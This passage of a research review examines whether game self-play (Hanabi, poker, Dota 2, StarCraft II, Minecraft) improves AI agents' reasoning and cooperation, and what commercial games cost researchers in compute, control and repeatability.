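The imitation column is a control. These models trained on 25,000 games played by a larger model, so they learned from good play without playing themselves. For the smallest model, imitation produced more than half the gain of self-play.

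Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Playing against random moves did not improve reasoning, and playing against a fixed language model improved it only until the learner found ways to exploit that opponent. Against one version of Google's Gemini, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, while a self-play learner stayed close to 50% because its opponent improved too. These comparisons used the same games and answer format, so they are good evidence that an improving opponent matters.

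The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The first three models in the table are base models, trained mostly to predict text, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and finish with an answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

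Self-play can damage reasoning as well. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win means less for that player than for the other. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game, and training on

advantage = R − *b*,

where R is the reward from the game just played. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

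To find out what carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics answers. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but 28% of the answers. These results fit the idea that a habit carries over where it is useful, though a model may also work through cases because a problem calls for it.

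A later study, *Stratagem* (2026), also found that game self-play improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games. None of their eight tests included a second agent, so the gains are evidence about reasoning but not about teamwork.

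### Does training on Hanabi improve teamwork elsewhere?

Ramesh and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter Hanabi-trained model on a different cooperative task, a group guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents there are. If the total is 20 too low, the group hits the target if every agent adds 2 but overshoots by 80 if every agent adds 10. Each agent therefore has to allow for how the others will react to the same message.

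The model won 61% of 200 games before training on Hanabi and 73% afterwards. A repeat of the test gave 60.5% and 71.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model also improved at answering questions about events in long documents, by 1.6 percentage points at the shortest length tested and 6.4 at the longest. Its average on a test of following instructions rose by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. When given ten attempts at each mathematics problem, it solved the same share as before.

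The guessing result is encouraging, but it might not reflect better cooperation. The gains on long documents suggest that the model got better at keeping track of earlier events, which would also help it adjust its guesses from round to round. The model also learned from about 6,000 examples from games played by OpenAI's o3, with ratings of the possible moves, rather than from self-play, so it may have picked up some of a stronger model's general judgement. Ramesh and colleagues compared it only with the same model before training. Comparing it with a copy trained in the same way on a competitive game would show whether Hanabi's cooperative nature mattered.

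Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, made a comparison of this kind. They trained copies of another 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or a small version of Hanabi, and one copy on all three. They then tested the models on seven sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, alone and in two existing systems that combine several agents. In one system, agents debate the answer. In the other, called AutoGen, they work on it together. The average scores were:

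| Training | Alone | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games taught skills for debate and that Hanabi taught skills for collaboration. Both specialists in competitive games scored higher on debate than the Hanabi specialist, which fits the first claim. But the poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist on collaboration, which does not fit the second.

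These averages also depend heavily on a few questions. In the tests of models working together, the model trained on all three games beat the untrained one by 3.0 points. About 70% of that lead comes from five questions: three of the 30 in one mathematics competition and two of the 40 in another. Each competition counts as much in the average as a test with hundreds of questions.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is more informative about teamwork than a test score, which doesn't measure how agents used each other's messages. They sorted the debating agents' failures by type and found that failures between agents, such as ignoring another agent's contribution, fell by 11.5%. Formatting mistakes, repetition and similar faults fell by about 7%. But the comparison used the model trained on all three games, so it doesn't show whether Hanabi was responsible.

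They also repeated Liu and colleagues' test of fixed opponents and got a more extreme result. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert opponent scored zero in all five other games, including a larger form of poker. Even careless play would normally score some points, so the model had probably stopped producing legal moves. The model trained through self-play scored above zero in every game.

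### Agents for many commercial games

DeepMind has tried to give an agent broader skills by training it on many games. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on a small Gemini model. The agent sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning, in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim.

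DeepMind then tested the agent in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed at least some attempts in 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for its predecessor. It also did clearly better than its predecessor in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The tasks are hard for people new to the games, who succeeded 19% of the time on a smaller set of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the time on a smaller set of the ASKA tasks. Minecraft is a weaker test of transfer than ASKA because Gemini's training data contained plenty of material about Minecraft.

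The agent could also improve in a new game, ASKA, without human demonstrations. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored recordings of the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually passed them all. These scores depend on how well the Gemini model judges a recording.

SIMA 2 became worse at some other tasks after learning to play games. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model in programming, 15.4% lower in a mathematics competition and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The drop in science is large, especially as the training data included ordinary text to prevent such losses, although DeepMind calls the losses minor. Liu and colleagues' models improved in mathematics after playing games, probably because they wrote out their reasoning as they played. SIMA 2 instead had to learn to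 produce key presses and mouse movements, which have little to do with mathematics.

These tests involved one playing agent at a time. The nearest thing to a team was a larger Gemini model that watched the game and gave SIMA 2 instructions, for example to build a campfire from a diagram, but the two did not cooperate as players. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at NYU, called the result interesting. He was open-minded about its use for robots, but noted that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the version that DeepMind's Moufarek and Bolton (2026) described in *From Atari to EVE Online*.

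*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a different DeepMind project, in which a team of four general-purpose agents had the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody assigned them roles. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They divided up the work, shared what they learned and recovered one another's lost items, and they won after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

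Here, skills learned outside the game carried over into it. It probably helped that the Minecraft team acted by writing code, which newer language models do very well. Earlier Gemini models without game training had to use a keyboard and mouse in SIMA 2's training environments, and they succeeded in only 3–7% of tasks. The Minecraft team's single successful run doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed. Giving the same task to one agent, or to four that can't communicate, would help measure that.

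### What became of the methods

In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues suggested that methods like AlphaStar's could help with personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, which must also act in real time on incomplete information. Berner and colleagues likewise presented games as a step towards real-world problems.

In 2018, OpenAI reused Rapid, its Dota 2 training system, to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, first in simulation and then on a real hand. This is a clear case of a training method working outside games, though it involved a single agent. Baker and colleagues used the same system for hide-and-seek, and their training method also worked when they changed the rules. In one variant, three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner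 before the seekers could move and walled them in with boxes. These agents had trained on the new rules, so only the method carried over.

Self-play has since spread to language models. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both cite OpenAI Five as a precedent, and Yuan and colleagues also cite AlphaStar, but neither group directly copied those systems' training methods. Yuan and colleagues' method limits the size of each update in the same way as OpenAI Five's, but that technique comes from proximal policy optimization, a general-purpose method. AlphaStar's league has been reused for other StarCraft agents and for poker, which are also games.

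Writing for DeepMind, Moufarek and Bolton make the broader claim that AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, "applied these foundations" from its work on games. AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures and had no opponents, so the connection is general experience with neural networks rather than self-play or leagues. Moufarek and Bolton mention AlphaStar only as a milestone in games and do not connect it with assistants, cars or robots.

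The methods seem to carry over most easily where a computer can run many attempts and score each one automatically. Games, mathematics problems and a simulated hand all allow this. A personal assistant is harder to train this way, because its success depends on what a particular person wanted.

### Testing whether lessons about cooperation carry over

Findings about cooperation in one game do not always hold even in other games. For example, training with varied partners worked in capture the flag and Overcooked but much less well in Hanabi. Anyone applying such a finding to software agents that share an office task would need to repeat the comparison on that task.

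The finding with the strongest case for applying more widely is that partners can each use a sensible code for communicating and still misunderstand each other. Hanabi agents from separate training runs failed this way, and so did leading language models in Hayler and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game. The causes may differ, because the language models had not developed their codes through self-play in that game.

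Showing whether an individual agent's cooperative skill carries over requires a stricter test. Better reasoning raises a team's score even if the agents are no better at working together, so the test must compare the gain in a team with the gain alone. Yuan and colleagues' averages allow a rough comparison. Training on Hanabi added 1.3 points when the agent worked alone and 2.4 in the cooperative system, a difference of 1.1. Training on poker added 0.6 alone and 2.4 in the system, a difference of 1.8. If the difference measured cooperative skill, poker would have taught more of it than Hanabi. The differences are too small to support that conclusion, but there is no sign in them of a special benefit from the cooperative game.

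A better experiment would also use unfamiliar partners. Ten copies of one model played the guessing game together, and Yuan and colleagues report results for one trained model at a time. Mixing trained and untrained models on one team would show whether training helps an agent work with others or only with copies of itself.

The partners should sometimes have their own interests, too. DeepMind's next project could provide such a setting. Moufarek and Bolton describe plans for research in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people trade, form alliances and fight wars in one shared universe. The work begins in an offline copy without human players, where researchers could study how agents negotiate and change alliances before any of them play with the public.

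## What does a commercial game cost the researcher in money, control and repeatability?

Researchers could answer many open questions about these agents by retraining them with one thing changed. They can afford to do this in Hanabi, but a full training run took months in Dota 2 and weeks in StarCraft II, on thousands of processors. The publishers of both games also own the software and can change it while the agents are still learning. The best-known results therefore come from one or two runs that outsiders can't easily repeat.

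### The computing bill

OpenAI measured the computation it used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a full day. Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the match against OG, or about 6.7 × 10²² calculations over ten months.

The 770 figure covers only the graphics processors (GPUs) that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Another 30% went on the GPUs that chose the agents' actions, 30% on the ordinary processors that ran the game, and 10% on everything else. The figure also leaves out failed experiments and any training before the last restart from scratch.

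Running the game cost so much partly because the agents needed a constant supply of fresh games. In small-scale tests, training on the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI also spent more on computing to finish sooner. Making the batches eight times larger took about eight times the computing power but sped up early training only about 2.5 times, so reaching the same rating took about 3.2 times as much computing. Berner and colleagues suspected that larger batches would help more later in training.

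For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues report machine time instead of calculations, so the two budgets don't compare directly. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs):

12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days,

or about 46 years on a single TPU. A "TPU" here is a device with eight cores. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates what the same run would cost an independent researcher. The 44 days are 1,056 hours, and Google charged $8 an hour for such a device, so the price is

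1,056 × 12 × 32 × $8 = $3,244,032.

This leaves out tuning, testing and the ordinary processors that ran the matches. Han and colleagues put those processors at 50,400 cores, and each cent charged per core-hour would add about $530,000.

A fast game makes cheap experiments possible, but training a large learning system on it can still be expensive. An ordinary processor can simulate a turn of Hanabi in about 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 million turns in under three hours. Rainbow took about seven days on one GPU to learn from that many turns. Bard and colleagues estimate that training about 30 ACHA agents, on 20 billion turns each, took 100 years of processor time, which is probably an overestimate. Simulating the game accounts for only about two of those years.

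### What a single run can establish

OpenAI Five came from one training run, and the AlphaStar paper reports one full league. A single successful run shows that a method can produce a strong agent, but not how often the method would succeed or which parts of it mattered. About a third of the 50 two-player Hanabi agents that Bard and colleagues trained got stuck at low scores, so someone who trained only one would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Bard and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the learning curve of every run and to test the best agent in at least 1,000 games.

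Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test everything. They kept many design choices, including some large ones, for historical reasons or because of early trials. They also changed training settings during the run and kept the changes that seemed to work. OpenAI Five lost two matches in August 2018. In the last few days before those matches, the researchers repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network, hoping for a surprising improvement.

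For controlled comparisons, OpenAI used batches 16 to 24 times smaller than OpenAI Five's and trained for about a week. Four runs with identical settings typically differed by about 2 rating points, and a 2-point lead means winning about 58% of games. OpenAI couldn't afford to repeat every experiment, so it used this spread to estimate the uncertainty in the rest. With one run per setting, a difference of a point or two could easily be luck. AlphaStar's comparisons were also much smaller than its full training run.

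### Patches and surgery

OpenAI moved to a major new version of Dota 2 three times during training, because professionals play the current version. The last move came eight days before the match against OG. OpenAI also kept adding items, actions and observations. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team altered the trained network and continued training it, a procedure it called "surgery".

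Berner and colleagues write that they performed this surgery more than twenty times, although their dated list of successful changes has 15 entries. Only three of those are new versions of the game from Valve, so most of the surgery followed from OpenAI's own decision to start with a simple version of the game and extend it.

The aim of surgery is a new network that behaves exactly like the old one but has room to learn more. Suppose that one layer of the network turns its input *x* into *y*, and the next layer turns *y* into *z*:

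*y* = W₁*x* + B₁  and  *z* = W₂*y* + B₂,

where W₁, W₂, B₁ and B₂ hold the parameters. To add units to the first layer, OpenAI gave them random incoming weights in W₁ and set their outgoing weights in W₂ to zero. For example, if an old unit outputs 3 and the next layer doubles it, the result is 6. A new unit might output 0.7, but the next layer multiplies this by zero, so the result is still 6. Training can then raise or lower the zero if the new unit turns out to be useful. The incoming weights have to be random because identical units would receive identical updates and never learn different things.

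The weights for new observations, such as the time until certain creatures appear, also started at zero. The network's memory layer was harder to enlarge because it feeds its output back into itself. Starting the new weights at zero would have left the new units identical, while random weights of the usual size would have disturbed the old units. OpenAI chose small random weights, as large as it could make them without noticeably lowering the agent's rating. Enlarging this layer alone raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million.

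The agents adapted fairly smoothly to new versions of Dota 2, but new actions could cause trouble. One was "buyback", paying gold to revive a dead hero at once. At first, the network used buyback worse than the script that had previously controlled it. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and their play got much worse. To prevent this, OpenAI allowed a new action in only a few training games at first and gradually raised the share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, OpenAI went back and raised the share more slowly.

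Surgery could add parts to the network but usually couldn't remove them. After one abandoned experiment, 128 useless parameters stayed in the network. A team member later found by chance that setting them to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. OpenAI could not explain why zero was special.

### Training again from scratch

After the OG match, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, using the final versions of the game and the network from the start. Rerun trained from 18 May to 12 July 2019 and reached a win rate of over 98% against OpenAI Five. It used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the amount used to train OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped the run while Rerun was still improving.

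Berner and colleagues calculate that training from scratch twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. It would also have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, at 150 per run, which is nearly four times the actual total. They call the comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes without surgery. They also see no great need for surgery when the game and the design are settled from the start.

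Surgery also seems to have limited OpenAI Five's skill, since it levelled off below that of Rerun, a network trained from scratch. But Rerun had a simpler schedule of training settings, based on lessons from the first run, which may explain part of its lead.

Rerun is also the closest thing to a repetition of the experiment. This second network, trained from scratch, did at least as well as the first, so OpenAI Five's strength was not just luck in one long run. However, the same team repeated the experiment with the same code, which leaves open whether anyone else could do it from the published description.

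### What the publishers allowed

OpenAI needed Valve's help to use Dota 2 for research. Valve's scripting interface was somewhat slow for reading the state of the game, so the two companies added a faster method. OpenAI also had to use a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs, to load its own communication software into the game. The Dota 2 paper describes the network, settings and rewards in detail and links to recordings of the matches, but it lists no download for the trained network or the full training code.

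Blizzard Entertainment's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* announced a programming interface, a Linux version, recorded human games and support for offline matches between programs. It warned that patches might change the format of the recordings and delay new releases. Blizzard supplied the game itself as a binary, according to the 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues. Researchers can control this compiled program through the interface but can't readily inspect or change how it works.

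According to a copy of Blizzard's developer notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, researchers must accept an "AI and Machine Learning License" to use the Linux versions of StarCraft II, the maps and the recorded games. They accept it by typing the password "iagreetotheeula". The Linux versions listed include 4.9.3, on which AlphaStar played against people, and most or all of the versions used for the human games it learned from. A researcher who accepts the licence should therefore be able to run these versions for as long as Blizzard keeps the files online.

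The list of Linux versions ends at 4.10, although PyPI, a public repository of Python software, has interface definitions numbered 5.0.14. The interface also works in the ordinary Windows and Mac versions, but a team that trains on Linux may have to use an older version of the game than people now play. Official support has also slowed. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed Blizzard's C++ library for writing computer players as last updated in December 2019.

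AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating is harder to repeat because it came from Battle.net. Han and colleagues could not enter their own agent there without Blizzard's permission, so they invited four strong players to test it and did not claim an official level. DeepMind had permission but did not control the maps. Blizzard changed the selection a few weeks before the tests, and DeepMind avoided retraining AlphaStar by using only the four maps that the agent had trained on.

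DeepMind published recordings of AlphaStar's online games, the raw results, the design of the network, and pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run). Its list of released material doesn't include the trained networks or the full training code. Without the trained networks, outsiders can study how AlphaStar played but can't test it against a new opponent. Researchers who found a weakness in the Go program KataGo could train an attacker against it because KataGo is freely available.

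### Smaller and cheaper copies

Han and colleagues released the code and trained networks of TStarBot-X, their StarCraft agent. They trained it for 57 days on 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores. The speeds they report imply that its learners processed about a twenty-third as much data as AlphaStar's, or roughly an eighth as much per race, since TStarBot-X learned only one of the three races. It also played on only one map and without a camera. Even so, the run took almost 200,000 GPU-hours, and a faithful copy of AlphaStar's league had failed at this scale.

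*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used far less computing power to train agents for the full game on a single map, and those agents could compete with some of the built-in players. Each agent still took several days to train, which limited how many experiments the researchers could do.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) avoids the cost of running matches during training by having agents learn from a fixed selection of the human games that Blizzard released. All teams can use the same data, which makes it easier to tell whether a better result comes from a better method. The strongest agent won 90% of its games against an earlier AlphaStar network trained only by imitation. But this approach can't replace self-play, because recordings don't show how an opponent would respond to a strategy that none of the recorded players tried.

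### Fast simulators

In the usual set-up, the game runs on ordinary processors while the network learns on a GPU, and moving data between them takes time. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rewrote several multi-agent games so that both the game and the learning run on the same GPU. Their open-source software can run thousands of copies of a game at once. With agents that act at random, they measured these speeds in steps per second:

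| Game | Original, one copy | JaxMARL, one copy | JaxMARL, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5,000,000 |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17,000,000 |
| StarCraft battle, 5 against 5 | 83 | 540 | 2,700,000 |
| StarCraft battle, 27 against 30 | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

Most of the gain comes from running many copies together. A single copy of the new version of Hanabi was slower than the original. The last column overstates the new software's advantage, because a laboratory with many processors could run many copies of the original games too.

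Training times are a better guide. One training run was 14 times faster than with existing software in a simple game of moving particles, and 31 times faster in StarCraft-style battles. When many agents train in parallel in the particle game, Rutherford and colleagues report speed-ups of 12,500 times for independent PPO and 21,500 times for QMIX. With QMIX, they completed 1,024 training runs in 198 seconds, while the older software needed an hour and ten minutes for one.

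Researchers who can do a thousand runs can measure how much of a result is luck, and can test a method in more than one game. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, which found that half used only one environment and another 30% used two.

JaxMARL's StarCraft battles come from SMAX, which only approximates the original challenge. SMAX runs without Blizzard's engine, so researchers don't depend on the publisher, but its movement and fighting are simpler and its scripted enemy is harder to exploit. It also leaves out the gathering, building and scouting of the full game. A method that works in SMAX still needs to be tested in StarCraft II before anyone can say it works there.

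### The case for commercial games

DeepMind's researchers had good reasons to accept these drawbacks. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) considered it crucial that StarCraft had skilled players and was designed by people outside the research. *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016) also cites Blizzard's continual work on balancing the game and the professionals who had competed since the late 1990s.

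In an unbalanced game, an agent could win by learning one unbeatable strategy. Professional players have a strong incentive to look for such a strategy, and the publisher can patch the game if they find one. These patches take control away from researchers, but they also help make the game a demanding test.

Researchers designed the battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, and more than three years passed before others showed that agents could win several of them by following a timetable of actions. Skilled players with a reason to look for easy wins might have noticed this sooner.

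The argument is weaker when researchers simplify the commercial game, as OpenAI did by limiting the number of heroes. In a small-scale test, training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about 20%, so training on the full game might not have cost much more.

Hanabi suggests that researchers can get much of the benefit of a commercial game without most of the expense or loss of control and repeatability. It is a commercial game with experienced players, and its designer was not trying to suit a learning method. But its rules are short enough for researchers to write their own version, which no publisher can patch. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are expensive to use and make experiments harder to control and repeat because the games are large and researchers need the publisher's software. These drawbacks are easier to justify for testing whether a method can beat professionals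 than for finding out why agents cooperate, which takes many runs with one thing changed at a time.
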